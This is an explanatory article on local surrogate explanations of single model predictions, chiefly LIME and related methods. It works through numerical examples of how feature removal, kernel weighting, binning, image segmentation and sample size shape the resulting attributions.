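# Local surrogate explanations of single predictions and the problem of removing a feature

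## Explaining one prediction of an opaque model

A local surrogate explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave one output. It is made by altering a single input many times, running the model on each altered copy and fitting a much simpler model to the results. The numbers in the simple model then serve as the reasons for the original prediction, such as which words raised or lowered the score. People use the technique because many accurate models are too complex for anyone to read. Its best-known form is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

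The model is a function f that takes an input x and returns a number f(x), called the score. The input has parts, such as the words of a review, the patches of an image or the columns of a patient table. A feature is a part to which an explanation can assign credit. For a classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into classes, the score is usually the probability of one class, so each class needs its own explanation. The features in an explanation need not be the quantities the model computes with. For example, a text classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but an explanation can still use the presence or absence of words as its features.

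A black-box model is one that people know only through its inputs and outputs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says a model can be a black box either because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. A local surrogate can handle both cases, since making one requires only the ability to run the model.

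### One prediction or the whole model

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across a whole dataset, while a local explanation covers one prediction. The distinction hardly matters for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, because the same short list of coefficients applies to every input. Complex models have no such list. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gives the usual reason for explaining a single prediction instead, which is that relationships too complex to summarise briefly for all inputs are easier to describe for one.

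Explaining a single prediction can still reveal a serious fault in the dataset, even when the model's accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it was right on 94% of posts held back from training. Their explanation of one prediction attributed it to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

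Rudin thinks that explaining a model after training is usually the wrong option. The alternative is a model that people can read by design, such as a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree or a linear model with few coefficients. Keeping the number of coefficients small is important. *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter on interpretability, reserves "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, if for any. Rudin argues that when the data is a table with meaningful columns, such models are often about as accurate as complicated ones. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. By her account, a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts this equally well.

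She also argues that every explanation of a black-box model is wrong somewhere, because one that reproduced the model's output everywhere would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate can also match the outputs closely while relying on different features. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. A surrogate could reproduce its predictions fairly well from race, and a reader would conclude that the model uses race when it does not. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores.

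The fidelity argument applies in full to local surrogates, though Ribeiro and colleagues accept it and claim only that the surrogate matches f near the explained input. The argument about race applies less well. ProPublica worked with records of real people, whose features are correlated. A method that alters the input can change race while holding age and criminal history fixed, and if f does not use race, its output will not change. However, the altered inputs may not resemble any real person.

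There are also many situations where no readable model is available. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks some readability can be built in there too. A method that needs only inputs and outputs also has a practical advantage. As Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) pointed out in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, users can keep the form of explanation they already know when a better model of a different type replaces the old one.

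### Attribution, and a two-word review

Explanations come in many forms, including similar examples and rules. Local surrogates usually deliver a feature attribution, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat as a much narrower thing than explanation in general: it splits a single prediction into one number per feature. To write this down, let a mask z be a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each feature of the explained input that someone keeps and a zero for each that they remove. An additive attribution is then a simple model g of the form

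g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

where M is the number of features, φ₀ is the score with every feature removed, and each φ after that is the amount one feature adds when it is there. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave this family its name and showed that six existing methods belong to it.

The formula makes the strong assumption that a feature adds the same amount whatever else is present. In an invented example where this is false, a classifier reads reviews of at most two words and returns the probability that the review is positive. The review to explain is "not good".

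| Words kept | Mask (not, good) | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "not good" | (1, 1) | 0.1 |
| "good" | (0, 1) | 0.9 |
| "not" | (1, 0) | 0.4 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0.5 |

The contribution of "good" depends on whether "not" is already present. Adding "good" to an empty input raises the score by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9, but adding it to "not" lowers the score by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1. Both calculations are correct, even though the results have opposite signs. Adding "not" lowers the score in both cases, but by 0.1 on its own and by 0.8 next to "good".

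The obvious ways of choosing between these numbers also fail to add up. The score is 0.4 lower with both words than with neither, so the two contributions should ideally total −0.4. If each word gets the change it makes when added alone, the total is +0.3. If each gets its leave-one-out effect, which is the score with both words minus the score with only the other word, the total is −1.1. This word's contribution therefore has no single value until someone decides which comparisons to count and how much weight to give each.

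The difficulty remains in problems with more than two words. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order.

### Fitting a simple model to the scores

One way to decide is to choose the additive model that comes closest to all the scores at once. No choice of φ₀, φ₁ and φ₂ reproduces the four scores above exactly, because g has to give "good" the same effect in both rows where it appears. Least squares chooses the φs that minimize the sum, over all the masks, of the squared difference between g and f. For the four scores, this gives φ₀ = 0.675, with coefficients of −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". This g is off by 0.175 on each score. Each word's coefficient is the average of its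 two effects, so "good", which raises the score by 0.4 in one case and lowers it by 0.3 in the other, looks almost irrelevant.

Weighted least squares multiplies each squared error by a weight before adding them up, so that the fit stays closer to the points with large weights. In ordinary statistics, as NIST's *Weighted Least Squares Regression* describes, the purpose is to handle data of uneven quality, and precise measurements count for more. A local surrogate puts the same arithmetic to a different use. The scores usually contain no measurement error, since f normally returns the same number every time for the same input. The weight expresses how much a given altered copy matters, and normally it is larger for copies that resemble the explained input. (Writers on explanation also call the coefficients of g "weights", which is unfortunate. The weight of a sample goes into the fit, and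 the weight of a feature comes out of it.)

Two words give only two coefficients, but a real review might have two hundred words, and a list of two hundred coefficients explains little. Many of them would also be noise, because nobody can run the model on all 2²⁰⁰ masks and the fit has to rely on a sample. The standard remedy is to add a penalty for large coefficients to the sum that the fit minimises. *Linear Models*, a documentation page for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes the two common penalties.

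Ridge regression adds a penalty of α times the sum of the squared coefficients, so a larger α shrinks them more. In the two-word example, α = 1 halves both coefficients, to −0.225 for "not" and 0.025 for "good", so both words remain. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values instead. In this example, it reduces the size of both coefficients by the same amount until the smaller one reaches zero. When "good" has fallen from 0.05 to zero, "not" is still at −0.40. Because the lasso produces sparse models, it can also be used to select features, according to the scikit-learn documentation. A reader of this explanation would see only "not" and couldn't tell that adding or removing "good" changes the score by 0.3 or 0.4.

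### Where the methods came from

Attributions for single predictions predate deep learning's success, and some models need no special method to produce them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko open with a naive Bayes classifier that predicts whether a passenger on the *Titanic* survived. This is a simple probabilistic model whose equation, after taking logarithms, splits into one term per feature. The average passenger had a 32% chance of survival, and the model gave this one 67%. Being female accounted for the increase, while travelling third class and being an adult counted against her by different amounts.

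Most models do not split so neatly. Two general methods from 2008, one by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and the other by Lemaire and colleagues, instead hide one feature at a time and record how the prediction changes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show how this fails with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value alone leaves the answer certain to be 1, so each value gets a contribution of zero and the answer goes unexplained.

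They fixed this by looking at every subset of features, including the one in which all are hidden. The chance that the expression equals 1 is 3/4 when both values are unknown and 1 when either is known. The difference of 1/4 is split evenly, so each value gets 1/8. The first version of the method, in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values* (Strumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Sikonja, 2009), retrained the classifier for each subset, which is impractical for more than a handful of features because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. The 2010 version keeps the trained model, averages its output over possible values of the hidden features, and samples instead of going through every case.

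Image recognition researchers developed the one-at-a-time approach separately. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". This method, called occlusion, produces a readable map. But as in the "1 OR 1" example, if either of two regions is enough for the classification, covering one at a time will make both look unimportant.

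LIME followed in 2016. It removes many features at once, at random, and fits a weighted linear model to the resulting scores. A year later, Lundberg and Lee connected LIME with the work of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. They proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which gives each feature its Shapley value. This is the feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. They also showed that LIME's regression yields these values with different weights and no complexity penalty.

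Each of these methods needs a way to remove a feature from an input and a way to summarise the model's scores for many altered inputs as one number per feature. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 methods by these two choices and by the model behaviour they explain, which here is always the probability of one class. The choices are independent, so any way of removing features can be combined with any way of summarising the results.

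The scores in the two-word example come from deleting words, which is only one way to remove a feature. The 0.5 for "neither" is the classifier's output for an empty review, and people don't write empty reviews. One could instead replace "not" with a blank marker or another word such as "very", or retrain the classifier on reviews without "not". Any of these might change the 0.9 in the table, which would change the least-squares fit, the Shapley values and the leave-one-out effects.

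## How LIME fits a simple model around one input

LIME removes features differently for text, images and tables, but the fit that follows is the same for all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here G is a family of models simple enough to show to a person, and g is one model from that family. L is the local error, which measures how poorly g matches the black-box model f near x. The kernel πₓ defines "near" by giving each perturbed sample a weight. Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g. "Argmin" means the g that makes the total in the brackets as small as possible, and ξ(x) is that g.

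This definition leaves the family, the error and the penalty open. The version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested uses linear models, and its error is a weighted sum of squares:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(s) · (f(s) − g(z))²

The sum runs over random masks. For each mask z, LIME builds a perturbed sample s, a text or image that f can process. The surrogate g takes only the mask as input.

The kernel is πₓ(s) = exp(−D(x, s)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. An unaltered copy of x has weight 1, and the weight falls towards zero as the distance from x grows. For text, D is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For images, D is the straight-line distance.

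The penalty Ω(g) is zero if g has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite if it has more, so K is a strict limit. If K is 10, an explanation with 11 words is ruled out, however well it fits. Ribeiro and colleagues kept K constant in each experiment, though they suggest that it could be as large as the user can handle.

### The steps, on a two-word review

LIME first translates the input into a mask of all ones, which is (1, 1) for the invented two-word review "not good". It then draws N random masks. For each mask, it chooses how many features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then chooses which ones. For a review of 200 words, only about 3% of these masks remove five words or fewer. Most perturbed samples are therefore far from the original, and the kernel makes the fit local by giving nearby samples more weight.

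Next, LIME rebuilds an input from each mask, runs f on it and computes its weight. In this example, the distance is the number of words removed, and σ is set so that removing one word halves the weight. Because the kernel squares the distance, removing both words reduces the weight to 1/16. The last column of the table gives the scores of the best-fitting linear surrogate, assuming that each mask occurs once.

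| Mask (not, good) | Perturbed sample | Score from f | Weight | Score from g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | "not good" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| (0, 1) | "good" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| (1, 0) | "not" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| (0, 0) | empty review | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 1.03 |

The coefficients are −0.70 for "not" and −0.20 for "good". With equal weights, the coefficient for "good" was +0.05, so the kernel changed the sign of that coefficient. The weighted fit mostly reflects what happens when one word is removed from the full review, and removing "good" from it raises the score. The weighted fit therefore fits the empty review poorly, and g returns an impossible probability of 1.03 there.

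The example has only two words, so LIME could keep both. Normally it has to select K features first, and finding the best selection is impractical because there are more than 20 quadrillion ways to choose 10 words out of 200. Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut called K-Lasso. They start with a lasso penalty strong enough to make every coefficient zero and relax it until K features have entered the model. They then discard the lasso's coefficients, which the penalty has shrunk, and refit the selected features by least squares without a penalty. If K is 1 in the example, the lasso selects "not", and the second fit gives it a coefficient of −0.66.

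Finally, LIME reports the coefficients, usually as a bar chart or as coloured words in the text. Because the masks are random, a second run gives somewhat different numbers.

### Text, images and tables

For text, the simplest way to rebuild an input is to delete the words whose mask entries are zero. By default, the public LIME package treats a text as a bag of words, so it deletes every occurrence of a word together and gives the word one coefficient. This suits a classifier that only counts words. For classifiers that depend on word order, the documentation recommends a setting that treats each position separately and replaces a removed word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". The remaining words keep their places, and a repeated word can have a different coefficient at each position. A classifier that can tell "not good" from "good, not bad" needs this setting, although the placeholder may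 itself affect the score.

An image has too many pixels for an explanation to list, so LIME uses a standard segmentation algorithm to divide it into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. In the 2016 experiments, a zero in the mask turned the patch grey. The package instead replaces the patch with the matching patch from a second version of the image. This version can be one flat colour, or it can have each patch filled with its own mean colour, which is usually less conspicuous than grey.

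Ribeiro and colleagues applied the image version to a picture containing an acoustic guitar and a Labrador. The classifier, Google's Inception neural network, ranked "electric guitar" first (0.32), followed by "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). They explained each class separately with K = 10 and showed only the patches with positive coefficients. For "electric guitar", these included the fretboard, which looks much the same on both kinds of guitar. They think such an explanation can increase trust in a classifier even when its answer is wrong, because it shows the mistake is reasonable.

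Tables need a different approach, because a patient's age cannot be blank in a model that expects a number. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, note that the original proposal covered text and images and that the version for tables came with the public code. The default procedure they describe for numerical columns first cuts each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To make a perturbed sample, it picks a bin at random for each column. It then draws a new value from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin. The curve has the mean and variance of the training values in that bin. The mask has a one for each column whose new value falls in the same bin as the original.

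Suppose that the quartiles of age in the training data are 34, 49 and 63, and that the patient is 52. The feature in the explanation is then "age between 49 and 63". A coefficient of +0.12 means that, in the linear fit, the score is 0.12 higher when age is in this range than when it is in one of the other three. A one in the mask means that age stays in this range, even if the value changes. An age of 60 therefore counts as kept, while an age of 48 counts as removed although it is closer to 52. The weights don't reflect these distances either, because they depend only on how many columns have changed bins.

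For categorical columns, such as blood type, the package draws values according to their frequency in the training data and sets the mask to one when the draw matches the original. Both procedures need the training data, or at least summary statistics from it, so the table version requires a little more than the text and image versions, which need only the ability to run the model.

### Where the public code departs from the paper

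People who report a LIME explanation have usually run the public package, whose calculations differ from those in the 2016 paper. In the package, the lasso is only one option for choosing features. By default, for explanations of up to six features, the package adds one feature at a time, choosing whichever improves the fit most. For longer explanations, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. For images, the default limit is 100,000 patches, so in practice all patches are kept.

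The code also differs from the paper in the final fit, where it uses ridge regression with α = 1 instead of ordinary least squares. The ridge penalty halved both coefficients in the earlier fit to four equally weighted scores, but with 5,000 samples, the default for text and tables, it would shrink them by less than 0.1%. It shrinks them more when the kernel makes the weights very small.

The intercept, the constant φ₀, is a larger difference. Ribeiro and colleagues write g as a sum of coefficients with no constant, so g has to return zero for an empty input, but the code includes an intercept. In the two-word example with the same kernel, leaving out the intercept changes the coefficient of "not" from −0.70 to −0.08 and that of "good" from −0.20 to +0.42. Without an intercept, the coefficients have to account for the whole score instead of only the differences between scores. Those differences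 are closer to what people mean by a feature's effect, so the code seems better than the formula here.

Two smaller differences between the LIME package and the paper affect anyone trying to reproduce the published results. The package's kernel contains an extra square root, so a given width in the code corresponds to a σ about 1.4 times as large in the paper. For images, the package also defaults to cosine distance and only 1,000 samples.

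### The newsgroup classifier and the cost of explaining it

A support vector machine that looked at single words classified 94% of held-out newsgroup posts correctly. Its explanation ranked "Posting" and "Host" near the top, which suggested that it would do badly on texts from other sources. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, and accuracy fell to 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they removed many of the suspicious features by hand and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on held-out newsgroup posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Deleting the headers alone would not have been enough, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

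The web pages are good evidence because they do not depend on LIME being right. The explanation covered only one post, so the researchers had to count how often "Posting" occurred in the training data and collect new pages before they could say that the whole classifier was faulty.

Readers can also check a single explanation by deleting words from the input and running the model once more. A blog post in the LIME repository does this for a newsgroup message that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, assigned to atheism with probability 0.57. The surrogate's coefficients were 0.14 for "Host" and 0.12 for "NNTP", the name of the protocol that newsgroups use. If the surrogate is right, deleting both words should reduce the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the blog post reports that the forest's output was close to this. The check tests only one of the many possible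 combinations of words.

The time needed to explain a prediction depends on how long f takes to run and on the number of samples, not on the size of the training set. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples. Explaining one Inception prediction took around 10 minutes. Those times reflect the hardware and code of 2016, but an explanation still requires thousands of model runs. A model that takes one second per input would need about 83 minutes to process 5,000 samples one by one.

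### What a linear surrogate misses

Ribeiro and colleagues concede two limits. The first comes from the choice of features. Suppose that a model calls photographs "retro" because they have a sepia tone. Greying out one patch leaves the rest of the picture sepia, so the score may hardly change. LIME can only assign coefficients to patches, so its explanation will highlight parts of the picture even though the model is responding to the tone of the whole. Comparing the photograph with a version in natural colours would reveal this, but masking patches can't produce that version. Someone could add "sepia tone" as a feature, but they would already have to suspect that it mattered.

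The other limit is that the surrogate is linear. If f is strongly non-linear even close to x, there may be no linear model that approximates it well. This can happen when two words can stand in for each other. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "excellent", and the classifier returns 0.9 if at least one of them is present and 0.3 if both are missing. With the kernel from the two-word example, the linear fit gives each word a coefficient of about 0.09 and predicts 0.76 when both are missing, instead of 0.3. A reader would conclude that neither word matters much, although the score depends on having at least one of them.

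"Why Should I Trust You?" proposes measuring the fidelity of g on the perturbed samples and showing it to the user. The public code returns R², the share of the weighted variation in f's scores that g reproduces, which is 1 for a perfect fit. In the "superb" and "excellent" example, R² is only 0.21, so the user can see that the fit is poor. In the "not good" example it is 0.89, even though g is off by more than 0.5 for the empty review, because that review has so little weight. A high R² therefore shows that g fits well where the kernel puts the weight, but g can still be badly wrong elsewhere.

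### Trees in place of linear models

The objective also allows other kinds of surrogate, such as decision trees. A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. In the last example, a tree with three leaves fits exactly. It predicts 0.9 if "superb" is present, 0.9 if "superb" is missing but "excellent" is present, and 0.3 otherwise. The penalty Ω could be the depth of the tree. Ribeiro and colleagues mentioned trees but left them for future work. They later developed Anchors, which also relies on perturbed samples but produces if-then rules.

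Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a hybrid of a decision tree and a neural network. They first fit an ordinary decision tree to the weighted perturbed samples, then convert it into a small neural network with one unit for each test and one for each leaf. They also make the tests gradual, so the answer to a test such as "income above 40,000" changes smoothly around the threshold instead of switching abruptly. This lets them adjust all the thresholds and leaf values together by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the weighted squared error.

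One experiment compared three surrogates on eight tabular datasets, with a neural network of four hidden layers as the black-box model. Fidelity is the surrogate's R² on perturbed samples. Stability is the average cosine similarity between explanations of the same prediction from different random samples, where 1 means that the coefficients keep the same proportions.

| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, ordinary tree | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
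|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
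| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree has higher fidelity than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets. The largest gain is on California Housing, though an ordinary tree achieves most of it. On Ames Housing, which has 80 columns, the linear surrogate is clearly better than both kinds of tree. Changing how LIME draws its samples can also improve fidelity. GLIME, which does this and keeps the linear surrogate, scored higher than the neural tree on Breast Cancer (0.825) and Ames Housing (0.913).

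Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also tested deeper black-box networks and found that the linear surrogate's R² often fell below 0.2 with three or more hidden layers. They conclude that linear models fundamentally cannot approximate deep networks locally. This conclusion seems too strong, because in their main results the linear surrogate reached 0.886 and 0.865 on two datasets with a network of four hidden layers.

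The neural tree is less stable than the linear surrogate on all eight datasets, and considerably less stable on Digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this reflects the tree's greater expressive power, and that some variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help someone who computes many explanations and can pick the best, but most users compute only one, so the variation is a disadvantage for them.

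It is also unclear how readable the result is. All the study's measures are calculated from the models, and none tests whether people can use the explanations. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that a reader can still trace a path from the top of the tree to a leaf. But with gradual tests, an input goes partly down several branches at once, so the rule along one path describes the prediction only approximately. To prove that explanations change smoothly with the input, they define the explanation as the gradient of the fitted tree, which is again one number per feature. In the review with "superb" and "excellent", a reader could not learn from two such numbers that either word alone is enough.

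## How the choice of perturbations shapes the explanation

LIME's coefficients depend on two choices that have nothing to do with the black-box model f. Someone, usually the software's developer, decides which parts of the input count as single features. LIME then removes a random selection of those features in each perturbed sample. Drawing more samples reduces the error from the random selection, but it has no effect on differences that come from the choice of features.

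The review "not good" shows how much the choice of features can matter. With each word as a feature, the kernel-weighted fit gave −0.70 for "not" and −0.20 for "good". Someone could just as well treat the phrase as one feature, which leaves only two masks, so the fit is exact and the coefficient is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.40. More samples wouldn't make the two explanations agree, because both fits already use every possible mask.

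### Where the patches of an image begin and end

For images, the features depend on a segmentation algorithm. By default, LIME uses quickshift, which groups pixels by colour and position. Other settings or another algorithm would produce different patches. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) worked out how the segmentation affects the explanation of a very simple classifier, which returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise.

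Suppose LIME replaces removed patches with black and gives all samples the same weight. If the whole shape lies in one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get zero. If the boundaries divide the shape among p patches, each of them matters only when the other p − 1 are present. LIME keeps each patch with probability 1/2, so the coefficient of each of these p patches falls to 1/2^(p−1).

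| Patches that contain part of the shape | Coefficient of each | Sum of the coefficients | Surrogate's score for the unaltered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

The classifier returns 1 for the unaltered image in every row. Garreau and Mardaoui say that the result divides importance evenly between the patches. That is true for two patches, but with four the coefficients add up to only half as much, so a finer segmentation makes the same shape look less important. They also note that the coefficient halves even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into a second patch.

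Small changes to a picture can therefore change its explanation by moving the superpixel boundaries. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise can greatly alter the superpixels, and with them the areas that LIME marks as relevant, so it lets users select the patches by hand. DSEG-LIME, which Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) describe in *Which LIME should I trust?*, uses a large pretrained segmentation model to find patches that people can interpret more easily. But f may respond to textures or edges that don't follow the outlines of objects.

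### What the coefficients for a table approach

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, as the number of samples grows, the coefficients of default tabular LIME settle on values that an explicit formula gives. Their proof assumes numerical columns, a bounded f, and a fit without feature selection or a ridge penalty. When all samples have the same weight, the formula is equivalent to

βⱼ = (average of f when column j stays in its original bin) − (average of f when column j moves to another bin)

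The other columns vary at random in both averages. With the default kernel, the two averages become weighted averages.

If f does not use a column, changing that column does not affect f's output, so the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero. In Rudin's example of a rearrest model that does not use race, race would get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, no matter how strongly it correlates with the columns the model uses.

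The formula is linear in f, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. The explanation of a random forest is therefore the average of the explanations of its trees. Linearity also means that a small change in f, such as a slight numerical error, changes the coefficients only a little.

For a linear f that multiplies column j by λⱼ, the result is simpler still:

βⱼ = λⱼ × (m − m′)

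Here m is the mean of the values that LIME draws in the original bin, and m′ is the average of the corresponding means for the other bins. The coefficient is proportional to λⱼ, as one would hope, and doesn't depend on the kernel width. It depends on which bin the input value falls in, but not on the exact value.

### Two patients on either side of a bin edge

Suppose again that the quartiles of age are 34, 49 and 63, and that the ages LIME draws in the four bins average 27, 42, 57 and 72. Let f be a linear risk score that rises by 0.01 with each year of age.

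| Age of the patient | Mean age drawn in this bin | Average for the other three bins | Coefficient of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 34 | 27 | 57 | −0.30 |
| 34 to 49 | 42 | 52 | −0.10 |
| 49 to 63 | 57 | 47 | +0.10 |
| over 63 | 72 | 42 | +0.30 |

A patient aged 48 gets a coefficient of −0.10 and a patient aged 50 gets +0.10, although their scores differ by only 0.02 if everything else is the same. Between ages 35 and 48, the score rises by 0.13 but the explanation stays the same. Each coefficient correctly compares one age range with the rest. But a reader would conclude that age lowers one patient's risk and raises the other's, when f depends on age in the same way for both.

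One way to measure stability is to divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. This ratio has no upper limit at a bin edge, because the coefficient jumps by 0.20 however close the two ages are to 49. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) observed unstable explanations in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, and Garreau and von Luxburg suggest these jumps as a possible cause.

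The number of bins also affects the explanation. In one experiment, Garreau and von Luxburg explained the same prediction of a linear model with four bins per column and then with five. With five, every coefficient fell to nearly zero. The training values were spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the input lay near the middle. The middle bin of five has a mean of 0, and the other four also average 0, so m − m′ is zero and so is the coefficient, whatever the value of λⱼ. With four bins, an input just above zero falls in a bin with a mean of 2.5, while the other three average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.3 times λⱼ.

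People who care about the exact value of a column can use more bins or turn binning off. More bins make each jump smaller but create more edges.

### Credit for a distant part of a decision tree

The tests in a decision tree divide the inputs into boxes, each with a single score. Suppose a table has two columns with four bins each, giving 16 cells, and f returns 1 in one cell and 0 in the others. For an input inside that cell, keeping column 1 in its bin gives an average score of 0.25, because column 2 lands in the right bin a quarter of the time. Moving column 1 to another bin gives an average of 0, so the coefficient for column 1 is 0.25.

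An input in the same bin of column 1 but at the far end of column 2 has a score of 0, and changing column 1 alone would not change that score. But the two averages are the same as before, so column 1 still gets a coefficient of 0.25. With the package's default kernel, the coefficients would be 0.32 inside the cell and 0.23 far from it, so the weighting hardly distinguishes the two cases.

Garreau and von Luxburg call this an artefact and found it in the explanations of a real regression tree. They expect it to be less visible in tables with many columns, where an input is less likely to line up with a distant box. They also think that a complicated model's variation near the input will usually matter more, though this is a guess. They suggest fixing the artefact by basing the weights on actual distances instead of the number of columns that have changed bins.

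### Matching results for text and images

LIME first draws how many words to remove from a text, so when one word is present, the others are more likely to be present too. A word's coefficient is therefore not simply the difference between the average scores with and without that word. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) derives a formula in which a word gets a high coefficient if the average score with that word present is higher than is typical for the other words.

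One of their examples is a model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review with all three words and equal weights, the formula gives about 0.7 for "food", 0.2 for each of the other two and almost nothing for the rest of the review. The leave-one-out effects of all three words are zero, as in the "1 OR 1" example.

Some linear models score words by TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in a text and rare elsewhere. For these models, LIME's coefficient with a wide kernel is about 1.36 times the product of the model's own coefficient and the word's TF-IDF. The extra 36% arises because the model rescales each text's vector of scores to a fixed length, so deleting some words increases the scores of those that remain. The factor is roughly the same for every word and leaves the ranking unchanged.

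For a linear image model, Garreau and Mardaoui found that the surrogate's coefficient for a patch is the sum, over the patch's pixels, of the model's coefficient for each pixel times the difference between the original pixel and its replacement. A patch that already has the replacement colour therefore gets a coefficient of zero, even if the model depends heavily on that area.

Neural networks are not linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui tested how well this result holds for them. As coefficients in the linear formula, they used the network's gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel, averaged along a straight path between the original image and the replacement image. For each image, they compared the formula's five highest patches with LIME's top five by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. The similarity was 0.99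 for a small network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for a network of 12 layers and 0.35 for Inception, while a random choice would give about 0.05. The linear formula therefore predicts LIME's output well on very simple networks, but much less well on large ones.

### Why two runs disagree

The formulas describe what LIME would return with unlimited samples. A real run uses only a few hundred or a few thousand random masks. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *BayLIME* with a photograph that Inception classified as a Bernese mountain dog. On their hardware, a 20-second limit allowed about 100 samples, and three runs of that size highlighted noticeably different patches.

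The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Suppose an image has 20 patches, all samples have equal weight, and f's scores scatter around the linear fit with a standard deviation of 0.2. The typical error of a coefficient is then about 0.4/√n for n samples. The last column below shows how often a run would rank two patches in the wrong order if their coefficients with unlimited samples were 0.05 and 0.04.

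| Samples | Typical error of a coefficient | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 11% |
| 17,000 | 0.003 | 1% |

With 1,000 samples, the default for images, a patch with a coefficient of 0.30 would stay at the top in every run, but patches with coefficients close to one another would change rank between runs. A user who sees only the top five could therefore see different patches from one run to the next.

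Garreau and his co-authors also prove how many samples are enough to come within a given error of the limit, but these guarantees are too conservative to help choose a sample size. For ten columns, four bins and a score between 0 and 1, the guarantee for tabular data requires more than 10²⁰ samples to come within 0.1 with 95% probability. In their experiments, 5,000 samples were enough for LIME's coefficients to cluster around the theoretical values. The guarantees also get worse with a narrow kernel, because most samples then get little weight. *GLIME* (2023) deals with this by drawing the samples near the input.

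Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, but it doesn't make the coefficients more accurate. It only repeats the same error each time.

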